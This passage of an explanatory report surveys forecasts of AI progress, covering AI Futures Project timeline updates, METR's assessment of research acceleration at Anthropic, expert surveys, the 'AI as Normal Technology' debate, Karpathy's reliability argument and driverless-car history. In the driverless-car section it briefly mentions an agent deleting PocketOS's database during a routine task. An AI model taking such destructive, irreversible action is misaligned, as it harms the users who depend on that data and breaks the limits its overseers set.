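By August the medians had moved slightly earlier again. The two men's dates shifted by similar amounts in April but stayed two years apart, although they had the same evidence. Their judgements about the parameters therefore affected their forecasts more than several months of new data did.

### How AI 2027 has held up

The group has also compared the scenario with actual events. In February 2026 it estimated that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as in the scenario, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). In August it put the figure at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

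The scenario's most accurate prediction was for early 2026, a period it called "Coding Automation". Its predictions for mid-2026 were less accurate. It expected China to merge its AI projects and prioritize acquiring computing power, but the group saw no sign of either. It also expected better security than AI companies have achieved. On the other hand, it put the best Chinese models about six months behind the American ones, and the group measured a gap of about four months.

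AI's contribution to research speed was behind schedule in August, partly because the group had decided that AI was helping less in early 2025 than the scenario assumed. The largest error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI. The survey the group chose showed no increase, but the group thinks that AI is much more prominent than a year ago and that the survey may have been a poor measure.

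Robots come late in AI 2027. In one of its two endings, the US uses superintelligent AI to industrialise quickly and manufacture robots, but only after AI has taken over research. So the slow progress of humanoids at BMW and Tesla isn't evidence against the scenario's dates for software, and an Automated Coder in 2027 wouldn't mean that factories would soon run without workers.

### The November update

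On 10 November the group moved its forecasts earlier again, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's estimates that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it had been historically. On this one measure, progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

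They now forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. A company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

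| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's model, restricted to runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in AI's effect on research per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
| Growth in staff's self-reported productivity | mid-2028 |

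The agreement among the five methods is less impressive than it seems because they share much of their evidence. The self-reports come from informal polls, Claude rated Anthropic's automation levels, and METR was unsure how to interpret the company's redacted evidence. METR also wouldn't have been surprised by an overall acceleration of only 1.3 times. In that case AI would account for a speed-up of about 1.2 times, within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected for the year, according to thezvi.

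The earliest date deserves particular caution. Even with Kokotajlo's aggressive parameters, the group's model had put the chance of an acceleration of 1.7 by November below 4%. Keeping only the simulated runs that match this figure makes sense if the model is sound and progress has been unusually fast, but such an unlikely result could also mean that the model is wrong or that METR's estimate is too high. When the group also required runs to match an acceleration of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later. The group wanted to publish quickly because of the urgency, and warns that its modelling may contain errors.

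In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi, who blogs at thezvi, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody had slowed down and nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. That seems a more reasonable response to a single, heavily redacted report than treating 2027 as the expected year.

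### Why growth might slow after 2027

All these trend lines cover a period in which AI companies could increase reinforcement learning very quickly, because it started as a tiny part of their spending. If it takes up 1% of a model's training budget, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. If it takes up half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, argues on these grounds that horizons will return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of computing costs.

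The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series on AI and computing power, also expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027. He argues that many recent gains came from letting models compute for longer on each task. That makes every use more expensive, so companies can't keep increasing that time at the same rate.

The AI Futures Project's model allows for slower growth in computing power, but in the model automated research can make up for it by improving algorithms faster. METR's finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration gives this some support. But if the gains came from reinforcement learning that still took little compute to expand, progress could start to slow even as AI did more of the research.

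If the doubling time returned to seven months in January 2027, Malo and colleagues' forecast date for AI completing a work-month task at 50% success would move from September 2027 to about March 2028. At 80% success, the date would move from September 2028 to about September 2029.

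## Expert surveys and the case for a slower transition

Larger groups of experts expect AI to take over human work much later than the AI Futures Project does. Their dates depend heavily on how the question is worded, and such groups have repeatedly underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. The better arguments for a slow transition come from how long past technologies took to become reliable and to spread.

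### What the 2026 panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a demanding standard for AGI. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

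The median expert gave this an 80% chance and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters gave the same probability and a median date of 2047. News reports can easily drop the "if it happens". Experts put three-quarters of the conditional probability before 2065, so the overall chance is about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. It passes 50% only in the late 2050s. (This combines medians from separate questions, so it is approximate.)

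The question also asks panellists to predict the panel's future opinion, and a majority might not recognise AGI until years after it arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* and the related 2025 report both needed revision after critics objected to how the institute presented a question of this kind.

A company could hand nearly all its software work to agents long before any system met this standard in every office job. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October poll of 103 researchers that used a looser definition of AGI, a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said such a system already existed. The poll is too small to represent the field, but it shows that a date for "AGI" means little without a definition.

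### Two dates for nearly the same event

AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, gets answers decades apart to two questions that seem almost equivalent. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest AI Impacts survey, carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The project invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

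One question concerns "high-level machine intelligence", the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other concerns "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. These are the years by which respondents saw a 50% chance:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
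| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. The forecast date for every occupation should therefore be no later than the one for every task, but in 2024 it was 56 years later.

The 2098 date is a forecast of when occupations will become automatable, not of when people will stop working. The questionnaire tells respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the decades employers might take to install the machines shouldn't affect the date, though some respondents may have ignored that instruction. Full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report.

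*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that different respondents answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* points out that only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. It also notes that the question about occupations came after several about particular jobs, which may have made respondents think of more obstacles. AI Impacts could measure both effects by randomly varying the assumption and the question order.

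AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the 2023 answers to both questions and gets a median of 2073. This median is a compromise between two inconsistent answers and doesn't show which group was closer to the truth. The 2024 answers are also old for this subject, since the leading model's 50% time horizon was about 40 minutes when respondents gave them.

### How earlier short-term forecasts fared

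Forecasters have underestimated AI progress on several benchmarks. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that by the end of 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 24% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, which already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025.

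The 2026 panel made a similar mistake. The median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but weeks later, on 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling time of about seven months, which matches METR's original trend. The 129-day doubling time seen since 2023 would have given nearly six hours, so the experts seem to have extended a rate that was already out of date.

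The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon at 80% success was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. Starting from Mythos Preview, even the seven-month trend reaches that horizon in early 2027. Progress would therefore have to slow sharply for the experts' date to be right, which is possible but needs justification.

These examples are a good reason to discount the panels' dates for benchmarks. They are a weaker reason to discount the dates for whole occupations, because AI has often done much better on benchmarks than on real work. The examples may also be unrepresentative, since people tend to write about forecasts that failed badly.

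### AI as Normal Technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for a slow transition in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They consider AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are, and expect it to transform the economy over decades, with people remaining in control.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. A laboratory can invent a better model in months. Turning it into a product for hospitals requires finding out how it fails with real patients, and a hospital that buys it then has to retrain staff, change its procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes. These later steps take time of their own, so faster invention doesn't speed up adoption by the same amount.

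Electric motors are the main historical example in the case for a slower transition. Factories gained little from replacing one large steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which took decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes can hurt people. Hospitals used a tool from the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but an outside study found it missed two-thirds of cases. After such failures, hospitals have good reason to demand evidence from real use, which takes time to collect however fast the software improves.

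About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it assisted with at most a few per cent of working hours. According to Portfolio, the institute's experts expect that share of hours to reach only 18% by 2030.

### Replies to the essay

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI has spread faster than the personal computer, with at least 700 million people using leading systems each week. But adoption is very uneven and probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These figures count people who use AI at all, so they are only a partial answer to the essay.

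A stronger reply is that AI can help with its own adoption. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign the factory, an agent can read a company's manuals, connect its old software and train the staff. New companies can also organise around agents from the start and take customers from slower rivals. This reply is plausible for office work but weaker for a hospital that must wait to see what happens to its patients.

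The essay is also a weaker objection to forecasts about AI research, because AI companies build the agents, employ the people who use them and can change their own procedures within days. The share of Anthropic's code written by AI rose from a small fraction to more than 90% in under two years, and the company didn't have to persuade hospitals or regulators.

The essay's prediction that people will increasingly supervise AI has been partly right. At Anthropic, people still set directions and approve riskier code, but AI systems do nearly all the safety monitoring.

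In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with members of the AI Futures Project. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", and that strong AGI would not be normal if it were developed and deployed in the near future. They also agreed that most existing benchmarks would probably saturate soon while AI might still fail at mundane tasks, so a benchmark record alone doesn't refute the essay. They disagree mainly about whether and when strong AGI will arrive.

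### Karpathy's nines

Andrej Karpathy, who formerly led Tesla's self-driving AI team, gave a different reason to expect a slower transition in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that each additional "nine" of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the last. A demonstration that works nine times in ten has only the first nine. He thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there and put AGI about a decade away.

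People often treat this as an argument against METR's trend, but the two are compatible. On METR's curve, the odds of failure on a task of length $t$ are $(t/h)^k$, where $h$ is the 50% horizon. Mythos Preview's horizons of 17.4 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80% imply that $k$ is about 0.8. If $h$ doubles every 129 days, the odds of failure fall tenfold every

$$129\times\frac{\log_2 10}{0.8}\approx 536\text{ days}$$

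Each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about 18 months, compared with 20 to 30 months in Karpathy's account of Tesla. At that rate, on a task that takes a person about three hours, leading models would go from 80% success in April 2026 to 99% in spring 2028 and 99.9% in autumn 2029. METR's tasks can't test reliability that high, so these dates are only illustrative. Still, they suggest that the important questions are how many nines a job needs and whether an agent can gain some of them by checking its own work.

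Karpathy's own habits changed much faster than this. In January 2026 he wrote that he had gone from doing about 20% of his coding with agents in November to 80% in December. He could rely on them well before they were dependable because he still read and corrected the code.

### Driverless cars

Cars are a good test of the argument because engineers demonstrated self-driving decades before anyone could buy a ride.

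| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1995 | A Carnegie Mellon car steers itself for about 98% of a trip across the US, while researchers control its speed |
| 2009 | Google starts the project that becomes Waymo |
| 2015 | A blind passenger rides alone in a Google car on public roads in Austin |
| 2018 | Waymo starts a paid service in the Phoenix area, with safety drivers |
| 2020 | Waymo opens rides without a driver to the public there |
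| 2023 | Cruise, a competitor, loses its California permit after one of its cars drags a pedestrian |
| February 2026 | Waymo reports more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six US metropolitan areas |

Self-driving cars took 25 years to go from steering 98% of a long trip to offering the public rides with nobody at the wheel, which strongly supports Karpathy's warning about demonstrations. But once the service worked, it grew quickly. Waymo gave about 10,000 paid rides a week in May 2023, and that number doubled roughly every six months through February 2026. That month, Uber still arranged several hundred times as many trips and deliveries worldwide.

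Driverless cars still need people to support them. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any one time, for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles. They respond when a car requests help with a confusing situation, but they don't normally drive it. One assistant for every 43 cars is far less labour than one driver per car, though other people clean, charge and recover the vehicles. The *New York Times* reported in 2023 that Cruise had about 1.5 support workers per vehicle, so removing the driver doesn't necessarily remove much of the work.

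Software resembles driving in cases where one rare mistake can do serious, irreversible harm. Karpathy gives the example of a security flaw that exposes millions of people's personal data. A routine task can quickly become such a case, as it did when an agent deleted PocketOS's database.

Most software can tolerate more mistakes than driving can. A car has to react correctly within a second, while an agent can run tests, discard a bad attempt and wait for a reviewer, and staged release limits the damage from many of the mistakes that get through. Companies can also copy a working agent thousands of times without building thousands of vehicles or asking each city for permission. Software that needs only two or three nines of reliability should therefore become autonomous much sooner than cars did. For access control or medical devices, the history of driverless cars is a better guide.

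### Firms' use of AI and AI companies' revenue

In the US Census Bureau's business survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in the eight months to summer 2026. Half of firms will use AI by early 2031 if the share keeps rising by the same number of percentage points, or by late 2029 if the odds of use keep growing at the same rate. An older Census question put the share under 4% in September 2023, but it covered only AI used in producing goods or services, so joining the two series would make adoption look much faster than it was.

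Large companies are further ahead. McKinsey's August survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of respondents reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. The agents may not be producing much value yet, as the small rise in software releases suggests. But set-up costs could also hide early gains, and competition could force companies to pass those gains on to customers.

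AI companies' revenue has grown far faster than the share of American firms using AI. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, and press reports put it above $40 billion by mid-August 2026. It roughly doubled between 2025 and mid-August 2026, while the share of firms using AI rose by just over a fifth in about the same time.

Both can be true because existing customers are spending more. Average spending per firm would have risen by about 64% (2 / 1.22) if all the revenue had come from those firms, but consumers and foreign firms pay for a large part of it. The Census survey counts a firm once, whether one employee asks a chatbot for a slogan or agents write all its code. Revenue reflects that difference in use, but it doesn't measure how much of the work succeeds or who approves it.

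### Facts, definitions and institutions

Some of the disagreement with the fast forecasts is factual, mainly about how quickly AI will improve. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of Anthropic staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. People who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, by a similar amount in both groups. The groups therefore seem to disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about what the consequences would be.

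Anthropic's staff see more of the technology, but they also chose to work there and stand to profit from its success. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found a similar divide in interviews with 25 researchers. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. Opinions can also change quickly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some former sceptics partly changed their minds in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. The surveys described above were all complete by then.

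Definitions account for much of the distance between a forecast of 2027 and one of 2050. A Superhuman AI Researcher in one company would not satisfy the institute's definition of AGI. Agreed definitions wouldn't remove the whole dispute, though. Sarma and colleagues observe that people in the same organisations, looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. (Language models drafted most of their report, under human direction.)

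Economists' doubts are mostly about institutions and how the economy responds. *How fast is AI going to develop?* (Klement, 2026) describes a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The groups gave broadly similar probabilities to slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. But even if progress is rapid, only the AI industry specialists expected annual economic growth above 4%. Growth of 4% is far slower than doubling every year, although 2030 leaves little time to build robot factories.

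Institutional limits also differ from technical ones because people can choose to change them. A regulator can license a driverless car, and a manager can let an agent merge code without approval. People can also delay adoption by deliberately pausing it, so better benchmark scores aren't enough to predict how long it will take.

A forecaster can expect fast progress in AI and still expect slow adoption. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He expects a "diffusion gap" before AI actually does half of them, and gives a 25% chance that the gap will last less than three years and a 50% chance that it will last less than ten.
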